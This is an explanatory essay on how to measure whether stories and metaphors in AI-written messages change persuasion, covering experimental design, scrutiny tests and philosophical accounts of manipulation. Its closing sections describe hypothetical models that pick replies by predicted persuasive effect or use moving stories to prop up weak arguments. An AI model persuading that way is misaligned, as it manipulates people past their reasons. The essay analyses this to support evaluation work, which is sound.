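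This check is much weaker than comparing the messages claim by claim. The plain argument about Weir Road and the story about Ruth would both be summarized as something like "The council should close the road because this would prevent collisions", which leaves out the injured pedestrian. A message with ten statistics and a message with none could also have the same summary, although the number of claims is the best single predictor of AI persuasion found so far.

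The interview is the least well matched. GPT-4 had instructions not to introduce new arguments in it, and its text for the liberal side looked much like its text for the conservative side. The interview's weak results may therefore come from having less content.

Another result shows how easily a content effect can look like a form effect. Argyle and colleagues also measured how willing people were to respect those who disagreed with them. This willingness rose significantly only in the two conversational conditions, and only for the schools topic. Argyle and colleagues point out that GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in these chats, so the increase may have come from that argument rather than from the conversational form.

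A programming error in the immigration experiment also sent everyone with a neutral view a message in favour of immigration, when the side should have been random. Separate results for people with different starting views suggest the error didn't matter much.

The similar results across conditions are decent evidence that tailoring a message to someone's demographics adds little. They are weaker evidence that conversation adds little, because the exchanges lasted a few minutes at most. In the larger UK study by Hackenburg and colleagues, longer conversations were more persuasive than a written message. None of the conditions isolated a story or a metaphor, so we can't tell from these experiments whether either makes a message more persuasive.

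### What else changes in a rewrite

Randomly assigning texts to readers makes the groups of readers alike, but the texts can still differ in more than the feature being studied. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) explains that researchers can usually randomise only whole texts, although they want to know the effect of some feature inside them. *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* (Fong and Grimmer, 2023) gives an invented example in which negativity itself in campaign advertisements reduces turnout by 8 percentage points. Negative advertisements also differ from others in how often they discuss policy, which affects turnout too. As a result, a simple comparison of the two kinds gives a drop of 10.7 points, even though the researchers assigned the advertisements at random.

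The most obvious difference between the Weir Road versions is length, with 72 words in the story and 42 in the plain argument. An evaluator could add 30 words of seemingly neutral detail to the plain argument, perhaps about the council's consultation, but that detail might itself affect how persuasive the argument is.

Albertazzi, Pin and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Yourself*, tested how people react to irrelevant details. Participants had to judge which of two suspects had committed a series of thefts. They knew that each new clue had a 45% chance of pointing to the thief, a 30% chance of pointing to the other suspect and a 25% chance of pointing to neither. Two clues against the same suspect should therefore move someone from 50% to 69% sure:

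odds = (0.45 / 0.30)² = 2.25 to 1, or 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 69%

People's estimates of a suspect's guilt tended to drift back towards 50% after a clue that pointed to neither suspect, although such a clue should not have changed them. The drift was weaker when the same problem involved coloured balls drawn from urns. It disappeared when the story stayed the same but people were told there was no new clue instead of being given an irrelevant one. The irrelevant clues seem to have weakened the effect of the evidence people already had.

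If padding also weakens the effect of the collision figures, the plain version will persuade less than it should, and the story will seem more persuasive by comparison. The safest approach is probably to test both a short plain version and a padded one.

Tone is harder to deal with, because it may be part of the device. Fong and Grimmer advise researchers not to adjust for features that follow from the treatment itself, such as the negative tone of a negative advertisement. In their analysis of Donald Trump's tweets, those attacking the media or Hillary Clinton scored 45 points lower with Democrats, on a scale from −200 to 200, and 34 points lower after they adjusted for positive sentiment. The larger figure is a better estimate of the effect of Trump attacking someone in his usual way, while the smaller one is closer to the effect of an attack that sounds as positive as his other tweets.

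A story about an accident needs a character and some tension, so an evaluator shouldn't try to give the plain version the same amount of either. The two versions should match in vocabulary difficulty, because harder words aren't part of what makes a text plain.

*RATE* (2024) reports that a language model asked to change one attribute of a text, such as its sentiment, may also change the grammar or tone. The paper's solution is to have the model rewrite the text again to restore the original attribute. If the rewrites changed only that attribute, the twice-rewritten text should get the same scores as the original, but in the paper's tests the scores shifted.

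For Weir Road, the model would turn the story into a plain argument and then back into a story. Suppose the original story averages 59, while the plain version with all the claims and the restored story both average 58. The last point of the form effect would then seem to come from something the model lost in rewriting, such as sentence rhythm, rather than from the story form. *RATE* tested this method on reward models, which are programs that score a language model's output, so researchers would need to test whether it works as well with human readers.

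*VoirDire* (2026), which uses rewrites to study AI judges, warns that a rewrite may have changed the content even if it passes its checks. Its analysis suggests that these errors are acceptable only if they are small compared with the effect being measured, which is a hard standard to meet for a form effect of 1 to 3 points.

### Why one pair of texts isn't enough

Even a perfectly matched pair shows only how one story affected the persuasiveness of one argument. Suppose stories add 2 points on average, but the effect varies between pairs with a standard deviation of 3 points. If the effects are normally distributed, about a quarter of all pairs will have a negative form effect. An evaluator who tested only one of those pairs would wrongly conclude that stories make arguments less persuasive, and recruiting another 10,000 readers would increase the evaluator's confidence in that conclusion.

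Experiments that compare texts often fail to isolate the feature being tested. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles with text-based treatments from two leading political science journals. Of the 29 survey experiments, 97% used a single text for each condition, and in about two-thirds, some other feature of the text could have caused the result.

They recommend writing many versions of each treatment, and they tested this approach in a study of American support for protesters in Hong Kong. They mainly wanted to know whether people would be more willing to help after reading about a commitment the US made to Hong Kong in a 1992 law. They wrote 100 versions of the passage about the commitment and combined them with passages on other subjects, such as the protesters' bravery, which gave 555,660 possible texts. Reading about the commitment raised support by 5.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100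 among 1,983 people in 2019, and by 2.7 points among 2,072 people in 2020.

Many of the texts included dates from around 1990, which might have made the commitment seem either more solid or out of date. Because other texts didn't include these dates, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for them without running another experiment. The estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5 points.

The Hong Kong experiment measured the effect of a claim by varying its wording. To measure the effect of metaphor, an evaluation would instead vary the claims, comparing a metaphorical version of each with a plain one across many topics. Argyle and colleagues had a similar safeguard, since GPT-4 wrote new persuasive messages for each participant. Language models can now easily write hundreds of pairs, so most of the work is in checking that both versions in each pair make the same claim.

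### When people disagree about the paraphrase

Some metaphors will fail the check however carefully the evaluator works. If Davidson is right, part of what "Weir Road is an artery of this town, and it is bleeding" makes people notice isn't a claim at all. Readers may also disagree about the part that is. Suppose the message with the metaphor averages 58 and three writers each produce a different plain version:

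| Plain sentence in place of the metaphor | Average support | Form effect (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| "The danger on Weir Road is urgent." | 56 | +2 |
| "The town depends on Weir Road, and the road is in danger." | 57 | +1 |
| "Weir Road is getting more dangerous." | 59 | −1 |

The evaluator should report all three results. If most readers of the metaphor mention urgency and hardly any say that the road is getting worse, the evaluator should give the first row more weight. If readers are evenly split, the experiment can't show whether the metaphor helped, though it can still measure the total effect of the message.

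Another option is to choose a task in which the correct effect of the content is known, as in the experiments on irrelevant explanations by Musolff and colleagues, where it was zero. Half of the participants read the analyst's words and the other half watched an AI-generated analyst speak them. Including an explanation with the verdict added 2.4 points of influence in text and 3.5 in video, but the difference between the two could easily be due to chance. This design works only for questions with a correct answer, so it can't show how much a story should change someone's mind about closing a road.

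Economists have tried a related approach, in which everyone has the same data and an adviser offers an explanation of it. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, found that such explanations shift people's beliefs, and that how well they fit the facts is a key part of what makes them persuasive.

Batmanov and Galaty (2026) registered a trial, *Experiment on Narratives and Information in Persuasion*, to separate the effect of new information from that of a new interpretation. Participants look at a dataset and predict an outcome after receiving a recommendation from another participant. The trial varies whether the adviser knows more than the person making the prediction, whether the adviser adds a written explanation, and whether the two have the same interests. The main outcome is how closely people follow the recommendation. They plan to recruit 100 to 200 people to make predictions.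 The registry lists an end date of 31 December 2026 and has no results yet.

When an adviser has no extra information, any added effect of the explanation can't come from new data, but it may still come from content rather than form. "Sales rose because the company hired a new manager" is a claim that someone who has seen the sales figures could still deny. The trial should therefore do more to separate the effects of two kinds of content, data and interpretation, than to separate the effects of content and form. To measure the effect of form, Batmanov and Galaty would have to present the same interpretation in two ways, for instance as a dry statement and as a story about the manager.

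### Estimating the effect without rewriting anything

Rewriting and checking every message takes a lot of work, so some researchers try to estimate a feature's effect from texts that already exist. In *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Imai and Nakamura (2024) use a language model to adjust for everything else in the text. As an example, they examine whether voters prefer candidates with a military background, using an earlier study's 5,291 ratings of candidates' biographies on a scale from 0 to 100. Biographies that mention military service may also differ in other ways, such as education, family and length.

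Imai and Nakamura had Llama 3, an open model, repeat each biography word for word, and recorded the 4,096 numbers that represent the text inside the model when it reaches the end. A neural network then learned to condense these numbers into a summary of the information, other than military service, that helps predict people's ratings. The final step, roughly speaking, compares biographies with similar summaries that differ in whether they mention military service.

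The method estimated that mentioning military service adds 4.9 points, with an interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods gave −4.3 and +45.7 points on the same data. A 46-point gain from such a mention isn't believable, so the new method is an improvement here. The method could also work for chatbots whose internal workings are secret, because an open model can repeat their replies.

The method assumes what Imai and Nakamura call separability, meaning that the feature can be changed without changing the other things that affect people's reactions. This is plausible for military service, since one can imagine the same candidate without it, but less so for a story. Removing the narrator, the events and the suspense from the story about Ruth leaves hardly anything except the plain argument. In simulations where the feature overlapped heavily with the rest of the text, the new method and the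 alternatives all performed badly.

An estimate may be unreliable if the rest of the text almost perfectly predicts whether the feature is present. For example, if all of a chatbot's stories are in the first person and none of its plain replies are, the method has no similar texts to compare. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) describes a trade-off between fidelity (how fully the method captures the rest of the text) and overlap (how many comparable texts exist with and without the feature). A fuller description leaves out fewer things that could distort the result, but it also makes comparable texts harder to find.

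Imai and Nakamura suggest a more direct test of their assumption. A person or a language model changes only the feature of interest, new participants rate the altered texts, and the researchers check whether the estimated effect stays the same. For a chatbot's stories, this would be very close to a matched-content experiment. An evaluator could run one on a few dozen pairs and, if the result agrees with the statistical method's estimate, use that method for rated replies that nobody has rewritten.

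## Testing whether a device weakens scrutiny

A form effect doesn't show that people stopped evaluating a message, since a story may also help them understand it. To test whether a device weakens scrutiny, researchers can present strong and weak arguments with and without it, then check whether argument quality affects persuasion less when the device is present. The few experiments that have done this with stories have produced mixed results. In some, people who read a story were less sensitive to the quality of the facts, but in another, the most absorbed readers were the most sensitive.

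### Good and bad reasons to buy a razor

The elaboration likelihood model predicts that people who think carefully about a message respond more to the quality of its arguments. *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, 1983) tested this on 160 American students, who looked through a booklet of 12 advertisements, including one for an invented razor called Edge. Half of the students read five strong claims about the razor, such as that it gave twice as many close shaves as its nearest competitor, and the other half read five weak ones, such as that it "floats in water with a minimum of rust". The advertisement also showed either two sports stars or two ordinary-looking people from Bakersfield, California.

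The researchers gave some students a reason to care about a razor called Edge. These students expected to choose a razor as a free gift and read that Edge would soon be on sale in their city. The others expected to choose toothpaste and read that the company was testing Edge only on the East Coast. Everyone then rated Edge from −4 to +4.

| Gift | People in the advertisement | Weak claims | Strong claims | Gap |
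|---|---|---|---|---|
| Razor | Ordinary people | −1.10 | 1.98 | 3.08 |
| Razor | Sports stars | −1.36 | 1.80 | 3.16 |
| Toothpaste | Ordinary people | −0.12 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| Toothpaste | Sports stars | 1.21 | 1.85 | 0.64 |

The gap between strong and weak claims averaged 3.12 points for students choosing a razor and 0.86 for those choosing toothpaste. On a scale from 0 to 100, those gaps would be 39 and 11 points. The students choosing toothpaste, who had less reason to care, still noticed the quality of the claims, but it affected them much less.

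The sports stars raised ratings by about 1.1 points among students choosing toothpaste and had no significant effect on the rest. The data don't show that the stars distracted the first group from the claims. In that group, the gap between ratings for strong and weak arguments was 1.08 without the stars and 0.64 with them, but there were only about 20 students per version, so a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. A cue can therefore make people like a product more without any detectable loss of sensitivity to the arguments, so evaluators have to measure that loss separately.

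*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) found much the same pattern with expert and non-expert sources in an earlier experiment on 145 students. The students heard a proposal that they should have to pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. The strong arguments relied on statistics, while the weak ones relied more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job. These materials would be a bad choice for testing stories, because the weak arguments were partly anecdotes and the test would mix up form and strength. The number of arguments should also stay the same, since it can itself act as a cue, like the twenty reasons in the cigarette advertisement.

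### From ten points to four

For Weir Road, the strong version could say that the closure would cut collisions from 12 a year to 7, and the weak version that it would cut them from 12 to 11 for the same £200,000. Each would appear once as a plain argument and once with the scene outside the bakery. The plain versions would also mention that a pedestrian was hurt in March, so that the claims match. Suppose average support comes out as follows:

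| | Strong argument | Weak argument | Gap (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 62 | 52 | 10 |
| Story | 61 | 57 | 4 |
| Form effect (pp) | −1 | +5 | |

The statistic to test is the interaction, which is the difference between the two gaps:

- interaction = (62 − 52) − (61 − 57) = 10 − 4 = 6 percentage points
- share of sensitivity removed = 6 / 10 = 60%

A campaigner with a good case would lose 1 point by telling the story, while one with a poor case would gain 5. The average gain of 2 points looks harmless because it combines these two effects.

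If the story instead averaged 65 with the strong argument and 55 with the weak one, it would have added 3 points to each and left readers just as good at telling the arguments apart. Averages of 66 and 53 would give a gap of 13, which would suggest that the story got people to take the figures more seriously.

Measuring an interaction takes many readers. If support has a standard deviation of 25 points, an evaluator needs about 545 readers per version, or nearly 2,200 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point interaction. That is four times the total needed to detect a 6-point difference between two versions. Even then, the interval around the 60% would run from roughly 30% to 90%. Evaluators should also report the gaps themselves, because the percentage means little if the plain gap is tiny, and a fall from 1 point to 0.4 is also 60%.

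They also need evidence that the strong arguments are stronger. In *Argument Strength and the Persuasiveness of Stories*, Schreiner, Appel and colleagues first asked students how suitable various reasons were for convincing a friend. The strong reasons they chose averaged 5.23 on a seven-point scale, and the weak ones 2.20. These ratings measure how convincing people find a reason, which isn't quite the same as how good it is. For testing scrutiny, it seems better to use arguments that also differ in merit, such as one for a plan that prevents five collisions and one for a plan that prevents only one at the same price.

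### Strong and weak facts inside stories

In three experiments of this design, reported in *Strategic Storytelling*, Krause and Rucker found that stories help weak arguments but can hurt strong ones. If stories only made people think about the good side of a message, they should help strong arguments too.

In the first experiment, 397 American adults read either a list of facts about an invented phone called Moonstone or a story containing the same facts. *Facts and stories* (2019), a summary of the research, gives an example of a strong fact (the phone could survive a fall of up to 30 feet) and a weak one (up to 3 feet). The pattern appeared in this experiment and in a second one with 389 people.

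In the third experiment, 293 people read about an invented flu medicine and could give their email address to learn more. When the facts were strong, 34% gave it after reading the facts alone and 18% after reading the story. This is the most useful of the three results because people give something up when they share an email address. It's also hard to explain if stories just make people feel positive. But nobody in these experiments had an existing opinion about the phone or the medicine. Residents who drive down Weir Road every day might check the collision figures no matter what they read first.

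The loss of scrutiny may also depend on where the facts appear. Krause-Galoni and Rucker, in *Fact versus Fiction*, found that people thought more about the arguments in a story when these were grouped together, and were no less absorbed in the story. The message about Ruth puts all its figures together, after two sentences of scene. A chatbot that spread the same figures across a ten-minute story might weaken scrutiny more.

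Schreiner and colleagues got a seemingly opposite result. In their main experiment, 82 German students each read four short stories in which a character gave three strong or three weak reasons for a claim. In one, a couple on a blind date discussed tuition fees. Some versions told the events in order and others scrambled them, but the paragraph of reasons was always in the same place. Strong reasons moved attitudes further than weak ones, by the equivalent of about 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. In the stories told in order, this difference was largest among the most absorbed readers.

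One explanation is that absorbed readers pay attention to everything in the story, including its characters' arguments. Transportation theory suggests instead that vivid imagery uses up the mental capacity people need to form objections. Schreiner and colleagues tested their readers' working memory and found that it made no difference to how much argument strength mattered. This is some evidence against the second explanation, although 82 people is a small sample for such a complicated pattern.

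Both results can be right. Krause and Rucker compared stories with plain facts, while Schreiner and colleagues had no plain version and compared more absorbed readers with less absorbed ones. A story could draw more attention away from the facts than a plain version would, and more absorbed readers could still notice more of those facts than less absorbed readers of the same story. The comparison with plain facts is more relevant to deciding whether a chatbot's stories weaken scrutiny.

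Labelling a story as fact or fiction can also affect scrutiny. Green and Appel describe research from 2006 in which people scrutinised a story's arguments more when they believed it was fact, at least if they didn't enjoy thinking hard. An evaluator should therefore present a chatbot's story the way users would normally see it.

### Other reasons for a smaller gap

Even a reliable interaction doesn't prove that storytelling itself weakened scrutiny. The scene with Ruth might distract people as any extra words before the figures could, so the evaluator should also test a plain version padded with extra words. If the gap shrinks to 4 there too, readers are scrutinising the figures less, but not because of the narrative form.

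A ceiling effect could also produce this pattern. Suppose the story had averaged 72 with the strong argument and 68 with the weak one. The interaction would still be 6 points, but the strong version may have already persuaded nearly everyone who was open to it. The ceiling can be well below 100 if some residents would never support the closure. A ceiling is a poor explanation when the story makes a strong argument less effective, as it did with the flu medicine.

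The story might also change how much people care about the issue. In the razor experiment, promising a different gift changed the gap a great deal, although the claims in the advertisement stayed the same. If the scene makes residents think of the closure as Ruth's concern rather than theirs, they may skim the figures for that reason. Evaluators can ask people how much the decision would affect them or, better, randomly tell some readers that the plan covers their own street and others that it covers a distant town.

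Finally, if the story conveys a danger that the plain version leaves out, readers have a reason to support even a weak plan and may need the collision figures less. That would be a sensible response to new evidence, so the two versions have to make the same claims before the evaluator can interpret the gap.

### What readers write, report and remember

Researchers often add other measures to learn what people were thinking. Some can help explain the result of comparing strong and weak arguments, but none can replace that comparison.

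The most direct test is to ask people to list the thoughts they had while reading. A resident who writes "One fewer collision for £200,000?" has examined the weak argument. A blank page is much harder to interpret. Students in the razor experiment listed an average of only 1.18 thoughts about the product, and neither the claims nor the endorsers affected their lists. Petty and colleagues think the measure would have been more sensitive right after the razor advertisement, before the students had seen the rest of the booklet. Schreiner and colleagues asked people to list only thoughts about the arguments, but most didn't follow the instructions. So although Chu and Liu found that people counterargued less when reading GPT-4's stories, that alone doesn't show they would have accepted worse arguments.

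Testing people's memory of the arguments is no substitute, since people can remember an argument because they thought it was ridiculous. In the exam experiment, the number of arguments students recalled was almost uncorrelated with how much they agreed (0.05 for the strong message and −0.09 for the weak one).

Transportation scales measure absorption fairly well, but a reader could score high whether she ignored the arguments or followed every word. Physiological measures have a similar problem. Researchers have tried heart rate, skin conductance and brain imaging, but Green and Appel warn against inferring a particular mental process from activity in a brain region involved in many.

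Evaluators can also ask people what influenced them, but this tests awareness, not scrutiny. People are often wrong about what influenced them, as when readers of the crime reports credited the statistics and overlooked the metaphor. Even a resident who knows that Ruth's story moved her may not have looked at the figures, and one who weighed the figures carefully may be unable to say a week later which one convinced her. It is best to ask after people have given their opinion, since asking earlier could make them correct for the influence.

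Implicit attitude tests measure associations that come to mind automatically, usually by timing how fast people sort words or pictures. Green and Appel describe a 2007 study in which smokers associated smoking with themselves more strongly after seeing a film whose main character smoked. Such a test can detect a change that people don't report, but it can't show how the change came about, because a good argument might strengthen an association too. The council also can't tell how a resident will vote from a stronger link between "cars" and "danger".

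Retesting people after a delay shows whether a change in attitude lasts. The elaboration likelihood model links lasting attitudes to careful thought, but stories can have lasting effects too, so a lasting change isn't necessarily a sign of scrutiny. *What if two involving stories contradict each other?* reports a study in which people read a text on one side of an issue and, two weeks later, a text on the other side. How well their first attitude held up was related to their general tendency to become absorbed in stories.

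Corrections give somewhat better evidence. Suppose residents learn after reading that Ruth had tripped over her own shoelace and no vehicle was involved. Their support should then fall to the level of people who never heard of her. If it stays 2 points higher, the story is still affecting them after they have lost the reason it gave, as the discarded explanations did in the experiments by Musolff and colleagues. The evaluator has to check that people believed the correction, because a resident who suspects a council cover-up has a reason to keep her opinion. Even warning people in advance may not prevent the effect. In a 2006 experiment by Marsh and Fazio, people read stories with factual errors, such as a character calling St Petersburg the capital of Russia. They repeated such errors on a later test even though the researchers had warned them that some of the information might be wrong.

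### Tracing the path from story to opinion

Many studies of stories use mediation analysis, a statistical method that estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate step. For example, suppose the story about Ruth raises absorption by 20 points on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with the plain argument. Suppose also that among people who read the same version, each extra point of absorption goes with 0.1 points more support for the closure. The method multiplies the two:

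indirect effect = 20 × 0.1 = 2 percentage points

That equals the story's whole average effect in the example above, but it doesn't show that the story works through absorption, because random assignment supports only the first number. The evaluator decided who read the story but not who became absorbed in it. Cyclists may find Ruth's accident more gripping and may also have already favoured the closure, which could produce the 0.1 even if absorption had no effect on anyone's opinion. Agreement could also come first, if people who have come to agree with a story remember it as more absorbing.

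Recording people's opinions beforehand helps, but it adjusts only for the differences researchers thought to measure. Deliberately changing how absorbed people are is a stronger approach. Hamby and colleagues (2017) had some people count how often a certain number appeared at the bottom of the screen while they read a story, which made them less absorbed than people who started counting afterwards. But counting also makes it harder to weigh arguments, so this method can't show whether absorption weakens scrutiny. Tiede and Appel (2020) found that people became more absorbed in a story after seeing a positive review of it. A review leaves the story and the reading task unchanged, but could also make readers trust the writer. If the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments shrank as absorption rose under several such methods, each with a different flaw, that would be fairly convincing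 evidence that the device weakens scrutiny through absorption.

### If cues are evidence too

Some psychologists reject the distinction behind all these tests. In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) propose a "unimodel", in which arguments and cues both persuade by serving as evidence for a conclusion. Kruglanski's later slides, *Appreciation and Override Processes in Attitude Change* (2020), present a message argument as a syllogism: products with a high ratio of quality to price are worth buying, product X has a high ratio, so product X is worth buying. He treats peripheral cues the same way. An endorsement, for instance, could supply the premise that an expert recommends the product, and the consumer adds the premise that experts are usually right.

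The unimodel can explain the razor experiment without a second route to persuasion. Recognising two sports stars takes less time than considering five claims about a blade. Students who expected to take home toothpaste had little reason to make the effort to consider the claims, so they relied more on the evidence that was easy to use. Both groups could have been reasoning in the same basic way, with different amounts of effort.

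Petty and Cacioppo's own research shows how hard it can be to separate cues from arguments. In an earlier study of a shampoo advertisement, attractive endorsers were just as effective with people who had reason to care about the product as with people who didn't. The researchers suggested afterwards that the endorsers' hair may have served as evidence that the shampoo worked. In the exam experiment, students rated the speaker's qualifications partly on what he said. Strong arguments raised this rating by 2.7 points on an 11-point scale, while telling students that the source was an expert raised it by 1.1.

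The psychologist Jan De Houwer makes a related argument about evaluative conditioning. On his propositional account, pairing a candidate with happy crowds changes how much people like her only once they form a belief about how the two are related. That belief could be specific, such as "she makes people happy", or vague, such as "she and happy crowds go together". The account fits the finding that conditioning is stronger in people who notice the pairings, although those people may simply have been paying more attention.

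It also makes a prediction that evaluators could test by printing the photograph of children cycling down an empty street with one of two captions, "What Weir Road would look like after the closure" or "The quiet side street that would get Weir Road's traffic". If all that matters is seeing the plan and the pleasant picture together, both captions should increase support. If viewers use the picture as evidence, the second caption should reduce support.

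*Dual routes or a one-way to persuasion?* defends the two-route view, concluding that the unimodel explains nothing the older model can't and that distinguishing kinds of persuasion helps researchers understand when and how attitudes change. The dispute may be hard to settle with experiments, because a theorist can nearly always find a premise that turns a cue into evidence. Even the pleasure of looking at a sunny street could count as evidence for someone who reasons, "I feel good about this plan, so it's probably a good one".

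If Kruglanski, Thompson and De Houwer are right, a smaller gap between strong and weak arguments can't show that the story about Ruth persuaded people by a route that avoids reasoning. But the gap still measures how much people's opinions depend on the quality of the arguments. Residents who read the story supported a plan that prevents one collision almost as much as a plan that prevents five. They may have ignored the figures or thought Ruth's accident outweighed them. Either way, a campaigner with weak arguments has the most to gain from telling the story.

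The evaluator can then test whether the scene persuades people by giving them good evidence for their conclusion. In an extra version, the narrator says the accident happened on Mill Lane, which the closure wouldn't affect, and a matching plain version gives the same location. If readers were using the scene as evidence about Weir Road, most of the 5 points it added to the weak argument should disappear. If 4 of the 5 remain, most of the effect comes from something that has no bearing on the plan. A single-route theorist could still say that these readers were reasoning from a bad premise, such as "a road must be dangerous if reading about it upsets me". Both sides would then agree that the readers had made a mistake and differ only on how to describe it.

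## When influence without argument is manipulation

Philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and the same leaflet about Weir Road is manipulative on some of their main accounts but not on others. An evaluator deciding which influence to limit therefore has to choose which feature makes it objectionable: too little deliberation, concealment, feelings that don't fit the facts, or a lack of concern for people's reasons. European law is narrower than any of these accounts because it also requires significant harm.

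### A fair chance to deliberate

In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2015), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an attempt to influence people's choices manipulative to the extent that it doesn't "sufficiently" engage their capacity for reflection and deliberation. His account is the closest to the tests that use strong and weak arguments to measure scrutiny.

Without the word "sufficiently", far too much would count as manipulation under the definition. Sunstein's examples include a friend who describes an option in a cheerful voice, a graphic government campaign against texting while driving, and a politician who argues for same-sex marriage by describing the lives of same-sex couples. Including "sufficiently" makes manipulation a matter of degree, with subliminal advertising clearly manipulative and a sign warning of deer clearly not.

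A harder case is a health warning that your risk of dying from heart disease "will triple" unless you change some habit. Suppose the risk would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000. The warning is true, but it alarms people more than the two figures would. Sunstein thinks it reasonable to call this mildly manipulative, though it may be justified if it saves enough lives. By the same reasoning, a campaigner gives residents less information to judge the closure of Weir Road by if she writes that it would cut collisions "by 42%" without saying that this means a fall from 12 a year to 7.

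Other versions of this idea say that manipulation bypasses reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) explains why this is hard to turn into a definition. If bypassing reason means that reasoning plays no part, even guilt trips wouldn't count as manipulation, and almost nothing outside science fiction would. If it means any influence that isn't rational, dressing up for a job interview would count, since one good suit is little evidence of what someone is like to work with. A similar problem arises for Google DeepMind's definition, on which manipulation subverts a person's reasoning.

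Sunstein avoids both extremes but doesn't say where manipulation begins. An experiment can show that a story narrows the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments, but whether the gap that remains is "sufficient" is a value judgement.

Sunstein's definition also has trouble with judgements that people rightly make without deliberating, such as an immediate liking for a food or a person. Using vivid pictures or associations to change that liking could be manipulation even though no deliberation was called for. Sunstein concedes this complication and credits the point to the philosopher Anne Barnhill, who also questions his account in a published commentary (Barnhill 2016).

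Sunstein has since moved towards describing manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people as capable of reflective choice (American Academy of Sciences and Letters, *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein*, 2026). To illustrate this, he tells the interviewer that he worked on his book for 15 years, has two children and two dogs, and doesn't know how he'll cope if people dislike the book. This is a good example of a guilt trip, but it is obvious what he is doing.

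### Hidden influence

That is awkward for the philosophers Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who define manipulation as hidden influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mean influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. The manipulator typically exploits a weakness in how people make decisions, such as a cognitive bias or a low mood.

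The account explains why people feel used when they later find out how they were influenced. It also distinguishes manipulation from argument and coercion, since someone who hears an argument or is threatened with a gun knows how they are being influenced.

Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, argues that hiddenness is neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. A guilt trip can be manipulative even when its target sees what is happening, and so can nagging and peer pressure. A nurse who assists at your operation may affect you without your noticing, but isn't manipulating you. Those who think manipulation must be hidden can reply that a person who sees through a guilt trip and gives in anyway has acted on a bad reason and has not been manipulated. But this means denying that some of the most familiar examples count as manipulation.

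For stories and metaphors, the bigger difficulty is deciding what readers must be aware of. Residents can see the word "artery" on the leaflet, and they know that a campaigner wants their support. If that is enough, almost no story or metaphor counts as hidden. But in the experiments where crime was described as a beast or a virus, hardly anyone thought the metaphor had influenced them. If people must also be aware of the effect, much ordinary writing counts as manipulative, including writing whose author didn't know that a word mattered.

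Some philosophers say instead that the manipulator's intentions have to be hidden. This condition seems more useful for Weir Road. Suppose a property developer would profit from the closure and pays someone to write up Ruth's accident under the name "A Neighbour". Residents would read the story without knowing that someone who stood to profit had paid for it.

### Feelings that don't fit

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by the state of mind the manipulator tries to produce. In his account, beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals, and manipulating someone means trying to make theirs fall short. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation. Attention falls short if too much of it goes to something less important to the decision. Iago manipulates Othello in all three ways, leaving him with false beliefs, groundless suspicion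 and a fixation on a handkerchief.

This account suits vivid messages well because it allows a message to frighten people about a road that really is dangerous. The message counts as manipulation if it causes more fear than the danger warrants, or if a detail such as a shoe distracts readers from the cost and the collision figures. An evaluator could check for some of this by asking readers how many collisions they think happen each year. If readers of the story say 40 and readers of the plain version say 12, the story has left them with a false belief, even if every sentence in it is true.

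Nagging is also a problem for this account, because a parent can give in to it without having any false belief or unsuitable feeling. Noggle extended the account in 2025 to cover nagging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noggle's newer version is that manipulation induces a mistake, and that acting against your own better judgement is one kind of mistake.

Philosophers also disagree about whose standard counts. In the 1996 version, manipulators try to produce a state they themselves regard as faulty, while other philosophers use an objective standard. The difference matters for AI because it's unclear whether a language model has any view about how much fear 12 collisions deserve.

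### Not caring about reasons

Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. On this view, a manipulator uses some method of influence without caring whether it reveals reasons for the target to think, feel or act as the manipulator wants. The manipulator doesn't have to hide anything or intend to mislead anyone.

Klenk's account may be the most natural one for AI systems. In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model to pick a chatbot's replies by their predicted effect on the listener's opinion, not by whether they gave the listener a good reason. The account would therefore seem to count this procedure as careless even when the chosen reply was accurate and helpful.

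The drawback is that two identical messages can get different verdicts, so evaluators can't find carelessness by reading a single output. They would have to look at how the model chooses. For example, they could ask it to argue for the Weir Road plan that prevents five collisions and for the one that prevents only one. If it tells a moving story in 20% of its replies for the good plan and 60% for the poor one, it is using stories to make up for a lack of reasons. That would be a finding about the model's propensity, and the test needs no human readers.

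Philosophers still disagree about whether a system without human intentions can manipulate anyone. Some say manipulation needs no intention, some say machines manipulate only in a looser sense, and others focus on designers who took too little care. An evaluator can measure the system's influence without settling this question.

### The same devices in different hands

The table applies the four accounts to invented uses of the story and the metaphor. "Yes" means the message would probably count as manipulative under that account.

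| Message | Too little deliberation | Hidden influence | Faulty state of mind | Carelessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's neighbour tells the true story to show what a collision is like | No | No | No | No |
| A campaigner openly uses it to sell the plan that prevents one collision, knowing that readers will skip the figures | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A resident who wrongly believes that collisions are rising writes that the road "is bleeding" | Unclear | No | Depends on whose standard | No |
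| A model tests 12 openings and keeps the bleeding artery because it scores best, and collisions really are rising | No | Unclear | No | Yes |

The campaigner in the second row hides nothing, so a rule against hidden influence would allow the case that most worries people who study scrutiny. The resident in the third row sincerely thinks the alarm is fitting, so he isn't manipulating anyone under Noggle's 1996 account. He is under an objective standard, because collisions have held steady at 12. In the last row, readers end up with a suitable level of concern, and only the way the model produced it looks bad.

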